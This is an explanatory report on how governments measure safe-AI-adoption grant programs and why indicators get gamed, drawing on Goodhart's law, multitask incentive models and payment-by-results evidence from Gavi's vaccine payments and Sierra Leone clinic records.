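# Outcome indicators for public programs that fund safe AI adoption, and how to keep them from being gamed

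## What are safe-AI-adoption programs, and what do governments count when they judge them?

A safe-adoption program spends public money to help organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) while limiting the harm from its use. Much of the money goes to small and medium-sized firms. Governments pay mainly because they expect AI to raise productivity. They promise "safe" or "responsible" adoption partly out of concern for the people affected and partly because they worry about take-up. In *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published by the federal industry department (ISED) in June 2026, ministers argue that people will not adopt a technology they consider dangerous.

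Safe-AI-adoption programs fund roughly four kinds of support: direct funding, training, advice, and testing and certification. Grants and repayable contributions cover part of the cost of software, equipment and the staff time to install them. Under *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative (RAII) for Northern Ontario*, from FedNor, the federal development agency for that region, a company can normally claim back up to half of its eligible costs and has to repay the contribution later. Training teaches staff to use AI tools and, in some courses, to notice when the tools go wrong. Advice usually comes from a consultant who studies the business and writes a plan for it. Independent testing and certification give buyers some assurance that a product does what it should. Canada plans a certification program of this kind.

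Canadian ministers worry that AI systems will make some wrong or biased decisions on consequential matters in hiring, lending, healthcare and public services. They also worry that personal, health and financial data are more exposed than before, that criminals use AI for fraud and extortion, and that chatbots can be unsafe for their users. In a small firm, a screening tool might throw out good applicants, or an employee might paste customers' medical details into a public chatbot. Many of the people hurt would be outside the firm that received the grant, and some would never learn that AI had played a part, yet the firm usually fills in the report.

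### The basic terms, with a smoke alarm

Suppose a town council pays its fire service to hand out free smoke alarms. The alarms handed out are the program's *output*. More homes with a working alarm would be the *outcome*, the change that follows from the output. Fewer deaths and injuries in fires would be the *impact*, the final effect on people.

An *indicator* is anything the council measures to see how the program is doing. An indicator becomes a *target* when someone is expected or paid to reach a certain level of it, as when the council tells the fire service to hand out 5,000 alarms by December.

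A small town may go years without a fatal fire, so its council can learn very little from counting deaths. It needs a *proxy*, an indicator that stands in for something nobody can measure directly or in time. One proxy is the share of homes where a visiting officer tests the smoke alarm and it works. The number of alarms handed out is also a proxy, but a much less direct one, because an alarm may never be installed.

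*Gaming* means improving an indicator in ways that do not advance the goal it stands for. A fire service that is paid for each smoke alarm it gives out could leave a crate of them in the lobby of an apartment block, give second alarms to households that already have one, or invent addresses. Only inventing addresses is lying, and an officer who leaves the crate may just be busy and may not think of it as cheating. The *stakes* are whatever someone gains or loses depending on the number, such as a bonus, next year's budget or a good story in the local paper.

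In a safe-adoption program, the grants and training places are outputs, safer practice inside firms is an outcome, and fewer people harmed by those firms' AI is the impact. The number of firms using AI is an outcome if the goal is adoption, but for safety it mostly measures exposure to risk, because something can go wrong at each additional firm.

### What Canada counts

Canada has published more than most governments about how it judges its AI spending. The prime minister launched the national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026 with three headline numbers: $200 billion of additional economic growth, 250,000 new jobs, and a rise in AI adoption from just over 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. The 12 percent is Statistics Canada's figure for the share of businesses that used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025.

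ISED sets out eleven outcomes for the strategy. The first is to protect Canadians, particularly children, against AI risks and online harms, including by safeguarding personal information and making AI more transparent. It has no numerical target or date. A few others, such as the plan for an international alliance, also lack numbers. The outcomes with numerical targets concern jobs, training, adoption and growth. Another includes $200 million towards improving Canadians' health but has no target for the improvement.

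If the number of businesses stays the same, raising adoption from 12 to 60 percent means five times as many firms use AI. If the *harm rate*, the number of harmful events per AI-using firm per year, does not change, total harm also rises fivefold. The rate would have to fall by four-fifths to keep total harm at today's level. New adopters might be safer than early ones because they use AI for more routine tasks, or less safe because they have no IT staff, but the adoption figure would be 60 percent in either case.

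Ministers have promised new privacy and online safety laws, and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models and tracks emerging risks. Defenders of the strategy could argue that Canada deals with harm through these measures, not through adoption schemes. That is a sensible division of labour, and a grant program shouldn't be expected to do a regulator's job. But a grant program still has some effect on harm, recorded or not, because it changes how many firms use AI and its conditions change how carefully they use it.

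The earlier national program is an example of how official evaluators judge this kind of spending afterward. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) covers a $443.8 million program, running from 2021 to 2031, meant to support the "responsible adoption and commercialization of AI" as well as research. (The evaluation is dated January 2025 but includes data for the fiscal year that ended on 31 March 2025, so it must have been finished later.) Much of the work went through three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. These are some of the indicators the evaluators used for the institutes.

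| Indicator | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements with partner organisations | 450 by 2026 | 907 in 2024–25 |
| Partner organisations reached | 800 by 2026 | 713 |
| Active partnerships | 250 by March 2026 | 357 in 2023–24 |
| Projects on the societal implications of AI | 2 a year | 14 to 25 a year |
| Partner firms "better equipped" to develop, adopt, use or commercialise AI | 50–70% | 76–100%, depending on the institute |
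| Partner firms with improved outcomes, such as productivity gains or cost savings | 30–50% | 62–86%, depending on the institute |

Some of these results are probably excellent, but at least two of the targets seem to have been easy to meet. The program already had 314 active partnerships in 2021–22, at the start of the period, so it had passed its 2026 target of 250 before it had time to do much. It also beat its target of two projects a year by a factor of seven or more, which is mainly evidence that the target was low.

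The number of projects on societal implications is the closest thing in the table to a safety measure, but it is an output. Twenty-five projects could change the behavior of hundreds of firms or of none. "Better equipped" is closer to an outcome, but it combines four abilities in one number, so a firm that got better at selling AI counts the same as one that got better at using it carefully.

The most useful safety figure comes from a survey of firms that had worked with the institutes. Asked which capabilities had improved, 64 percent named AI model development and 22 percent named AI ethics and governance. The 22 percent is an outcome measure related to safer practice, and it is much less flattering than the figures in the table. It is also shaky, because it represents 34 firms, and only 20 percent of Amii's partners and 30 percent of Mila's and Vector's answered the survey. Firms that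 liked the program may well have been keener to reply, and some that did not choose ethics and governance may already have had decent rules.

The evaluators used eleven questions to assess whether engagements, investment, collaboration, skills and research had increased, whether the AI sector was producing "economic and social benefits", and whether the funding model was efficient. They did not ask whether AI caused less harm, although that could count as a social benefit, and they credited the program with advances in AI ethics and safety based on interviews and surveys. They also left out the part of the program that paid for AI standards, because the Standards Council of Canada, which runs it, is a Crown corporation (a state-owned body at arm's length from ministries). That part cost only $8.6 million, but standards are one of the more direct ways such a program can affect safety.

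On 13 October 2026, Canada's minister for AI announced another $500 million over five years for the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, bringing the total to $700 million, according to FedDev Ontario's *Government of Canada expands support to adopt and commercialize artificial intelligence* (2026). FedDev Ontario is the federal development agency for southern Ontario, one of several regional agencies that distribute the money. ISED's *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative* divides the spending into three streams: helping firms and non-profits adopt AI, helping Canadian companies sell it, and funding the local organisations that support both. The stated purpose of adoption is to improve productivity, competitiveness, growth and resilience.

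In Northern Ontario, FedNor wants projects to work towards at least one of two results: businesses and organisations investing in the adoption and commercialisation of innovative technologies, and businesses that are "innovative and growing". Responsible AI is not one of these results, but firms can spend grant money on it, and applicants must show, where appropriate, that they have considered responsible and ethical use and have mitigations in place.

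FedDev Ontario's *Application guide for businesses* sets different requirements for project results and responsible AI. The guide belongs to an earlier round, which FedDev Ontario's *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative* dates to 22 October to 20 December 2024, when the initiative was worth $200 million. For project results, applicants had to give values that were "measurable and verifiable" and expect to report on them while the project ran. For responsible AI, they had to describe their plans for human oversight, accountability and cybersecurity, and successful firms had to attest to their commitment. Writing down who checks the AI's decisions may help a firm notice that nobody does. But firms make these descriptions and attestations at the beginning, and the oversight they promised can lapse later.

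The measured results also leave out anything that happens after a project ends, because applicants had to count results from the project's start date to its end date. Projects last one to two years on average. If a hiring tool begins to reject the wrong people six months after the project closes, that harm isn't counted.

Public announcements use even simpler measures. *Minister Solomon announces $8.5M for 40 AI projects* (2026), from ACOA, the agency for Atlantic Canada, leads with the money and the number of projects. CABHI's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the Quebec government announced nearly $14 million for 63 organisations and expected the projects to help consolidate more than 1,700 jobs.

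### The UK, New Zealand and Australia

In June 2026 the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* promised a package of schemes "backed by over £200 million" to drive responsible AI adoption. This is separate from the £200 million that the paper gives to TechFirst, a technology skills programme for young people. The paper also describes a £100 million fund for testing AI tools in live business settings, a scheme in which firms and regulators will try out AI together, and a consortium to write guidance on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems can be trusted.

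The clearest numbers in the paper are about training. The government has committed to upskilling 10 million workers by 2030, and by April workers had received more than 1.7 million courses. The first figure counts people and the second counts courses, so someone who takes three courses adds three to the second and at most one to the first. The course count also doesn't measure whether anyone became more skilled. Ministers expect "measurable results" from the £100 million fund without naming the measure. They are also setting up an AI Economics Institute, which will use data from businesses to track how AI changes jobs and growth. The institute would be well placed to track harm too, but its announced remit is economic.

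New Zealand's AI Advisory Pilot, which began in January 2026, gives a firm expert advice and co-funds a plan and the cost of carrying it out, up to $15,000. About 150 businesses had joined by September, when the minister added 120 places and extended the pilot to June 2027, according to the New Zealand Government's *Government extends AI support for small businesses* (2026). The business network behind the pilot also co-funded AI courses for about 650 firms over the year to June 2026. These figures all measure participation. The minister justified the extension by citing strong numbers of applicants and encouraging feedback, so take-up helped to decide whether the pilot continued. Ministers presented the pilot as a way to save small firms time and money, not as a safety scheme.

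The Australian Government set up four AI Adopt Centres in 2024 to help small and medium-sized firms take up "responsible AI-enabled services", with the aim of productivity and economic gains. Its account of progress gives the number of centres but no figure for what they have achieved. It has a better indicator for its own agencies, 81 percent of which report that they have measures in place to monitor how effective their AI systems are. Counting safeguards comes closer to measuring safe practice than counting courses does. However, the agencies are reporting on themselves, and an effective system is not necessarily safe. A benefits office could monitor how fast its software processes claims and never check how many it wrongly refuses.

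### How close anyone comes to counting harm

Canada's strategy contains one real measure of harm to people, which counts as an impact in the terms above. At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, an AI system named CHARTWatch monitors patients' blood pressure, heart rate and other data, and warns staff hours before a patient deteriorates dangerously. According to ISED, a study in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* found that unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 percent after the hospital switched it on.

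CHARTWatch, though, reduces a harm caused by illness, whereas a safe-adoption program is supposed to reduce harm caused by AI. The hospital also had the advantage of already recording every death and of judging one system in one place. A grant program spread over hundreds of firms, each using different tools on different people, has neither advantage.

Canada may get more measures of this sort. Its first "AI mission", a $200 million program in healthcare, is supposed to have clear, measurable targets, and ministers mention shorter emergency waits and fewer avoidable visits as possible gains. They also write about monitoring and reporting AI incidents, but give no number. The national strategy, the 2.0 evaluation, the UK policy paper and the New Zealand announcement give no figure for the harm that supported organisations cause with AI. A safe-adoption program somewhere may already have an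 indicator for harm, and agencies may collect incident figures in project reports that they do not publish.

### An invented fund

As a simple example, suppose a fund gives 1,000 small firms £10,000 each, £10 million in all, to adopt AI safely. Assume that every firm goes on to use AI, and that without support, 4 percent of AI-using firms would cause a harmful incident in any year, such as leaking customer data or wrongly refusing a loan. All of these numbers are invented, and the 4 percent is there to keep the arithmetic easy.

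If the support makes no difference to safety, 40 of the 1,000 firms will cause an incident in a year, compared with 20 if it halves the harm rate. Either way, the fund spends £10 million and its managers can report the same figures for the usual indicators: 1,000 grants paid, 1,000 firms using AI and 1,000 signed commitments to responsible use.

Asking each firm whether anything had gone wrong wouldn't help much either. Even if every firm knew the answer and gave it honestly, 960 of the 1,000 would report no incidents that year if the support had done nothing, and 980 would if it had halved the number of firms with incidents. A minister could truthfully announce that 96 percent of supported firms had no incident even if the fund had prevented none.

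## Why does a measure get worse once something depends on it?

The invented fund's indicators were uninformative from the start, although nobody had cheated. An indicator can also start out informative and become less so once money or reputation depends on it. Several people described this in the 1970s, and their versions differ in ways that matter for a grant program.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

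In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to measure the money supply, and each bank tended to choose the measure that had had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

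The oil shock and high inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed these relationships anyway, but in most countries the one that broke down most was the one the central bank had chosen as its target. Chance may explain some of this. A bank that picks the steadiest of several past relationships will probably pick one that was steady partly by luck, and should expect it to become less steady.

In 1976, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The number becomes less accurate, and the work it measures gets worse. One of Campbell's examples was police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could inflate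 that share by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other burglaries, including some the burglar had probably not committed, which made the outcome less just. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that Campbell's version arguably came before Goodhart's.

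Campbell also compared Chicago's vote count with its census. Officials took elaborate precautions against fraud in the vote count and few over the census, yet people trusted the census and were suspicious of the vote. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes and very little had depended on the census. Canada's national figure for AI adoption is like the census, since a business gains nothing by answering Statistics Canada one way or the other. The results a firm reports to the agency that gave it a grant are more like the vote.

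Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This version is the easiest to remember and probably the least accurate. Goodhart and Campbell both described tendencies, and Campbell added that an indicator gets worse as more depends on it. Strathern's wording suggests that any target ruins a measure. Campbell's version is more useful for designing a grant program because it implies that an agency can limit the damage by lowering the stakes.

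Goodhart later added that authorities often want to show that they have met the targets they set, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it. For example, an agency that has paid 1,000 firms to adopt AI safely and the minister responsible for it would both like the results to show that the firms are using it safely.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal once somebody selects or acts on the proxy: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. Several can happen at once.

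Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. In its simplest form, the measure equals the goal plus a random error. Suppose the invented fund scores the safety plans of 3,000 applicants and gives its 1,000 grants to the highest scorers. Some of them are careful firms, and others scored well because an assessor liked their style. If luck varies as much as real quality, and both follow a bell curve, firms that score 20 points above average are typically only 10 points better than the average firm. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes this as seemingly the easiest of the four types to beat, because anyone who knows about the noise can discount the score. Discounting gives the managers a realistic forecast of how safe their chosen firms are, but it doesn't remove the error.

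Extremal Goodhart happens when a proxy reaches values well outside the range in which people observed its link to the goal. Suppose that among firms where each employee checks 5 to 20 AI decisions a day, those that check more have fewer serious mistakes. The fund's managers then reward firms for checking more, and some firms reach 1,000 checks per employee per day. In an eight-hour day that leaves under 30 seconds for each decision, and the employee probably approves nearly all of them. The link observed between 5 and 20 checks may not hold at 1,000.

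The damage from pushing on a measure depends on how large the gap between the measure and the goal can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the gap's distribution. If the tail is long, meaning that very large gaps are not that rare, pushing hard on the measure can be counterproductive. A few firms with superb documents and terrible practice hardly matter in a random sample of applicants, but they may make up a good part of the top of a ranking based on documents.

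Causal Goodhart happens when the funder's own action breaks the link between an indicator and the outcome it stands for. Careful firms tend to name one person responsible for AI, and they also tend to have fewer incidents. If the fund requires every firm to name someone, and they all do so honestly, the indicator rises to 100 percent, but the number of incidents may not change, because it was the firms' carefulness that prevented incidents. The indicator also stops distinguishing careful firms from careless ones.

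In adversarial Goodhart, someone else exploits the measure for their own goals. A consultant might study the fund's scoring rules and sell firms a ready-made AI policy that earns full marks. In the best-known example, the "cobra effect", British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. A fund that paid firms for each AI fault they repaired could have the same problem, because firms could leave easy faults in place, or introduce some, to repair later.

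### Paying for one task out of several

Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent for work that the principal cannot fully observe. Here the government is the principal and the firm is the agent. In most earlier models the agent had a single task, and the main drawback of performance pay was that it exposed the agent to bad luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks, some harder to measure than others. Performance pay then also affects how the agent divides time among them. Their example is the debate over tying teachers' pay to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

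Their central result is that rewarding one task becomes less worthwhile the harder it is to measure the other tasks that compete for the same time. In some cases the best contract has no performance pay at all. They prove this for a building contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose attention to detail can't. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner without attention to detail. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain point, so a fixed fee will buy that much work, divided however the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, only time spent on speed earns extra money, so the contractor puts all the effort into speed and the job is worthless. The fixed fee therefore beats any bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

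This depends on the two tasks competing. If doing one makes the other easier, there is more reason to reward the measurable one. The value of rewarding a task is the benefit of that task minus the benefit of whatever it displaces. If an extra hour of record-keeping is worth 1 to the government but displaces half an hour of safety work worth 4 an hour, the net value is 1 − 2 = −1, and the government would do better to discourage record-keeping.

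Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence was indirect. They cited studies finding that electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, where individual sales performance was hard to measure. That fits the theory, but nobody in those studies measured displaced effort.

The economist George Baker proposed a related test for choosing measures in papers from 1992 and 2002. A good measure responds to the agent's efforts in the same way as the goal does, so the mix of work that raises the measure most also advances the goal most. Clist (2016) applies the multitask model to aid in *Payment By Results In Development Aid* and explains that a high past correlation between measure and goal isn't enough, because the correlation has to hold once people are rewarded for the measure. Clist cites a test by Courty and Marschke (2008), who found that a performance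 measure tracked the real goal less closely once incentives depended on it.

### A firm that can do safety work or paperwork

Suppose the invented fund starts to pay its firms according to a safety score. A firm can put effort into real safety, *s*, such as testing its tools and correcting their mistakes, or into paperwork, *w*, which in this example makes nobody safer. The score is *s* + 3*w*. Paperwork earns three points per unit of effort because an assessor sees documents more easily than habits. The firm values safety at 1 per unit, since incidents cost it time and customers, and the fund pays it *b* for each point. The cost of effort is half of (*s* + *w*) squared, so each additional unit costs more than the one before. The firm's payoff is

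*s* + *b*(*s* + 3*w*) − ½(*s* + *w*)²

which is the same as

(1 + *b*)*s* + 3*bw* − ½(*s* + *w*)²

A unit of safety work therefore brings the firm 1 + *b*, and a unit of paperwork brings it 3*b*. The cost depends only on the total amount of work, so the firm puts all its effort into whichever brings in more. Safety work brings in more when 1 + *b* > 3*b*, or *b* < 0.5. The firm then adds safety work until the next unit would cost more than it brings in, at *s* = 1 + *b*. When *b* is above 0.5, paperwork brings in more, and by the same reasoning *w* = 3*b*. At exactly 0.5, the firm does equally well however it divides its effort.

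| Reward per point (*b*) | Real safety (*s*) | Paperwork (*w*) | Score | Paid to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 3.24 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 5.76 |

The scheme works up to a reward of 0.5. Raising the reward from 0.4 to 0.6 eliminates the safety work and multiplies the cost almost sixfold. A manager who saw only the score would think the increase had worked, since the score nearly quadruples. The result is worse than paying nothing, because a firm with no reward would still do 1 unit of safety work for its own sake.

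The model also shows why a past correlation can mislead. Suppose firms place different values, *v*, on safety. With no reward, each firm does *v* units of safety work and no paperwork, so its score equals its safety. An analyst would find a perfect correlation between the two and recommend the score. Then the fund adds a reward of 0.6. An ordinary firm with *v* = 1 switches to paperwork and scores 5.4 with no safety work. A conscientious firm with *v* = 1.5 still gains more from safety work than from paperwork (2.1 per unit against 1.8), so it does 2.1 units of safety work and scores 2.1. Ranking firms by score now puts the less safe one first.

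Real firms would not switch so abruptly. The model produces an abrupt switch because it assumes that an hour of one kind of work perfectly replaces an hour of the other and that neither becomes less useful as the firm does more of it. The model also assumes that paperwork is worthless, but if good records make safety work easier, a reward for records could raise safety.

This example also leaves out detection. If auditors caught half of the empty paperwork and removed its points, a unit of paperwork would earn 1.5*b* on average, and the firm would stay with safety for any reward below 2, four times the old limit. A funder can also keep the formula vague on purpose, which economists call strategic ambiguity.

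Reputation could reduce gaming or increase it. If customers hear about incidents and leave, the firm values safety more and the limit on the reward rises. If the fund publishes the scores and customers choose by them, the publicity has the same effect as a larger *b*, and a firm might turn to paperwork even though the cash reward is small.

The model also assumes that the reward leaves the firm's own concern for safety unchanged. Clist describes a study by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) of Israeli day-care centres that introduced small fines for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they had paid for. Companies may not react the way these parents did, but a firm that tested its hiring tool out of concern for applicants might come to see the testing as a service it sells to the fund, and stop when the funding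 ends.

### How people respond to a target

The firm in the model has only two options, but in a real program, firms, advisers and agency staff can respond to a target in at least six ways.

| Response | Example in a grant program | Is it dishonest? |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | A firm finds that its hiring tool rejects qualified people, and fixes it | No |
| Shifted effort | A firm cuts back on testing its tool to write documents that earn points | No, this is ordinary obedience to the rules |
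| Choice of easy cases | An adviser recruits firms with IT staff and low-risk uses of AI | Only if the adviser breaks or hides the rules on who is eligible |
| Retiming | A firm waits until its project closes to switch on a risky tool | Not unless the firm falsifies dates |
| Crossing a threshold by a hair | A firm with 79 points, where payment starts at 80, adds one document and stops | No |
| False reporting | A firm reports daily human checks that nobody carries out | Yes |

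Everything in the table except real improvement counts as gaming, but only false reporting is dishonest in every case. A firm can really improve and game the measure in the same month. A firm that runs 5 more tests to reach a required 80 has improved a little, but the threshold gives it no reason to run more.

Honest responses can distort a result as badly as lies. Suppose half of the firms that apply to the invented fund have a harm rate of 2 percent a year and the other half 6 percent, which gives the average of 4 percent used earlier. If the fund's advisers pick their 1,000 firms from the safer half, those firms will cause 20 incidents in a year instead of 40, even if the support does nothing. The fund would get the same result by halving the harm rate of 1,000 representative firms. The advisers may have had a good reason for their choice, such as wanting firms that could finish on time.

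If a program stops counting when a project ends, as FedDev Ontario's earlier round did, a firm that expects trouble with a tool can easily keep that trouble out of the count by delaying the launch until after the project.

Some cases are close to dishonesty. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, once paid secretaries by the keystroke, and stopped when it found that they were spending lunchtime tapping a single key repeatedly. Clist, following Baker, calls this gaming because the tapping served no useful purpose. The count was still accurate. Contractors in Texarkana, whose pay depended on how much their pupils' test scores rose, went further and taught the answers to questions in the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Most people thought this scandalous, but the contractors were right about what the contract measured.

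Clist uses "gaming" more narrowly than this report does, for acts like the key-tapping, and thinks the less suspicious distortions are probably more widespread and more important. If so, fraud investigators can deal with only a small part of the problem. They can prosecute a firm that invents its safety checks, but not one that neglected its testing to write the documents the fund asked for. Only the people who wrote the scoring rules can correct that kind of neglect.

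## What happened when aid donors paid for measured results?

Foreign aid is a good test of these ideas because donors have tied hundreds of millions of pounds to measured results, and researchers have sometimes counted the same results independently. Aid officials call these schemes payment by results, or results-based aid when the donor pays a government.

### The case for paying on delivery

Nancy Birdsall and William Savedoff of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, set out the boldest version of paying for results in *Cash on Delivery* (2011). A donor and a government agree on an outcome, such as the number of children who finish primary school and sit a test, and on a price for each additional child. An independent party checks the count, the donor pays, and the government chooses its own methods. If a ministry thinks buses will keep more girls in school than new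 classrooms would, it can buy buses without the donor's approval.

According to *Payment by results in international development* (Clist, 2018), supporters expected paying for results to show taxpayers what they had bought and to let governments experiment instead of following a donor's plan. They also expected that checking results would cost less than tracking every input and would improve the recipients' own statistics. Birdsall and Savedoff themselves cared less about the incentive than about "a better relationship between funders and recipients".

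The proposal also addresses part of the multitask problem, because a government paid for an outcome has little reason to produce unnecessary paperwork. But it needs an outcome that nobody can raise, or appear to raise, more easily by unintended means.

The Department for International Development (DFID), then the UK's aid ministry, became the most enthusiastic user of payment by results. Within about a decade it had 19 programmes with some payment by results. These were worth £2.2 billion over several years, and about 30 percent of that money depended on agreed outputs or outcomes.

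### Twenty dollars a child

Gavi, an alliance of public and private donors that supports vaccination in poor countries, began paying for results before DFID did. Under a scheme from the early 2000s, it gave each country a fixed amount for two years and then $20 for each child vaccinated above a starting number, or baseline. A child counted as vaccinated after three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Governments supplied the numbers from their own health records.

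In a 2008 *Lancet* paper, Lim, Stein and colleagues compared these official figures with household surveys, in which interviewers ask parents which vaccines their children have had. The countries in the scheme had reported vaccinating 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys implied 7.4 million, according to UW News' *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008). Gavi had paid $290 million, whereas payments based on the surveys would have been $150 million. Using the survey estimate, Gavi paid about $39 for each additional child vaccinated, rather than $20.

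Of the 51 countries, six overstated their increase by a factor of four, ten by a factor of more than two, and 23 by a factor of less than two. Eight understated it, and the university's account gives no result for the other four. In Niger and Mali, coverage was almost 100 percent in official figures but nearer 50 percent in surveys.

Ruth Levine replied for the Center for Global Development, the think tank that later published *Cash on Delivery*. Official counts had exceeded surveys for many years, in rich and poor countries alike, and Levine thought the truth usually lay somewhere between the two. Surveys can miss doses that mothers forget. Official counts can be too high because health workers may vaccinate the same child twice in a campaign, or tick the box without giving the injection. *The future of routine immunization in the developing world* adds that officials often divide the number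 of vaccinated children by a population figure from an old census. If the truth lay exactly halfway, Gavi would have overpaid by $70 million instead of $140 million.

A second reply, Center for Global Development's *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008), makes sharper criticisms. Lim and colleagues had too few surveys to compare every country in every year, so they filled the gaps with elaborate statistical estimates and published no equations. Their own check found that mothers' answers were about 70 percent self-consistent, which does not show that they were accurate. Eight countries under-reported, which does not fit the idea that officials inflated numbers for money.

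These are fair criticisms, but the old gap between records and surveys can't explain most of the overpayment. Suppose a country's clinics always overstate coverage by ten percentage points. If true coverage rises from 60 to 65 percent, official coverage rises from 70 to 75, and Gavi pays for the right number of additional children. It overpays only when the overstatement grows.

Worldwide, the gap between official and survey coverage grew from 12 points in 1999 to 16, as official coverage rose from 81 to 90 percent and survey coverage from 69 to 74. Three-quarters of the later gap existed before Gavi paid anybody. If officials had kept overstating by the same proportion as in 1999, about 17 percent, they would have reported 7.4 million additional children as 8.7 million, well short of the 13.9 million they did report. The proportion may have been larger in the poor countries that Gavi paid,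 but it would have had to be very large to explain the 13.9 million.

Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, looked at the timing more directly by comparing administrative figures with household surveys across several African countries. Fan and McQueston (2014), in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*, report that the study found a clear increase in over-reporting of the third dose after Gavi's payments began. The study also found that when governments replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil, official enrolment drifted away from the survey estimates, so schools seem to have misled their own ministries rather than a donor.

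This is the best evidence that the payments damaged the data, but the timing can't rule out other changes in the same years, and the evidence doesn't show who changed the numbers. Lim told the university that health workers might have kept poor records or felt pressure to meet their supervisors' targets. Such pressure can lead to over-reporting even without payments. *Assessment of immunization data quality of routine reports in Ho municipality*, a study in Ghana, describes a tendency for clinics to over-report to avoid repeated reprimands from senior staff.

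### Did more children get vaccinated?

A country that exaggerates its progress can still have made some. Clist cites a 2015 study by Dykstra and colleagues, who compared countries just above and just below the income limit for Gavi support and found that the support had no robust effect on vaccination rates. This comparison separates Gavi's effect from general progress well, but only for countries near the limit, which was about $1,000 of national income per person. The poorest countries could have responded differently.

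By contrast, *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* used household surveys, which governments could not inflate by padding clinic records, and estimated that Gavi support raised coverage with the same vaccine by 8.2 percentage points, with a plausible range from 2.5 to 14.0. The estimate is for eligibility for all Gavi support, not only the $20 payments, so it provides little evidence on whether paying per child worked better than simply giving countries the money.

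Gavi's own managers concluded in 2016 that a later version of its performance payments had mostly rewarded countries that already had coverage above 90 percent. That is a poor result for a scheme meant to reach children who were missing out on vaccines, and it could happen without any false reporting.

### What Gavi changed

By 2014 Gavi had closed the $20 scheme. Gavi's new guidelines, which Fan and McQueston welcomed, required countries to have an independent check on the quality of their records and to do two household surveys every five years. If two estimates of coverage differed by more than 5 percent, the country had to explain the difference and plan improvements. A year earlier, Gavi had only "encouraged" countries with discrepancies to invest in better data.

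It is hard to tell whether the new rules helped. The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, compare each government's figures with other evidence and adjust them. In 1999 they adjusted low-income countries' figures by less than one percentage point on average, but by 2017 they were cutting them by six points, according to the Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism*. The data stop three years after the rules changed, and the two agencies may have become stricter. Still, governments' figures remained too optimistic after the $20 payments ended, so those payments were probably not the only cause.

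Surveys can also lose their independence. Interviewers rely partly on children's vaccination cards, which had been a useful check on the clinics partly because nobody earned anything from them. But in one part of Nigeria, a program paid caregivers 2,000 naira for completing certain visits. *Uncovering and investigating reasons for inaccuracies in vaccine card records* includes an interview with a father whose family had presented a dead child's complete card as a living sibling's and collected the money. Only 2.4 percent of cases in the study's quantitative part involved such incentives, so they explain few of the errors in the cards.

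### Clinic registers in Sierra Leone

Innovations for Poverty Action's *Strengthening State Capacity in Health with Administrative Data in Sierra Leone* checked records child by child, which national comparisons cannot do. Researchers picked 120 clinics at random in four districts between 2016 and 2018, trained the staff in record-keeping and gave them feedback. Staff could also earn a small amount of phone credit, up to 20,000 leones, for running the vaccination work properly and keeping good records. Surveyors then visited the caregivers of 14,062 children under two and compared their findings with the clinics' records.

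Entries in a new register that the researchers designed were right for 72 percent of children. In a smaller follow-up with 1,343 children, the government's ordinary register was right for 79 percent. Most clinics made random mistakes, but staff at a "smaller but sizable" share of clinics deliberately inflated the number of vaccinations in the ordinary register. The new register was harder to fill in before or after the event and cut over-reporting by half. It also increased missed entries by 12 percentage points, because nurses who put off their paperwork found it harder to catch up.

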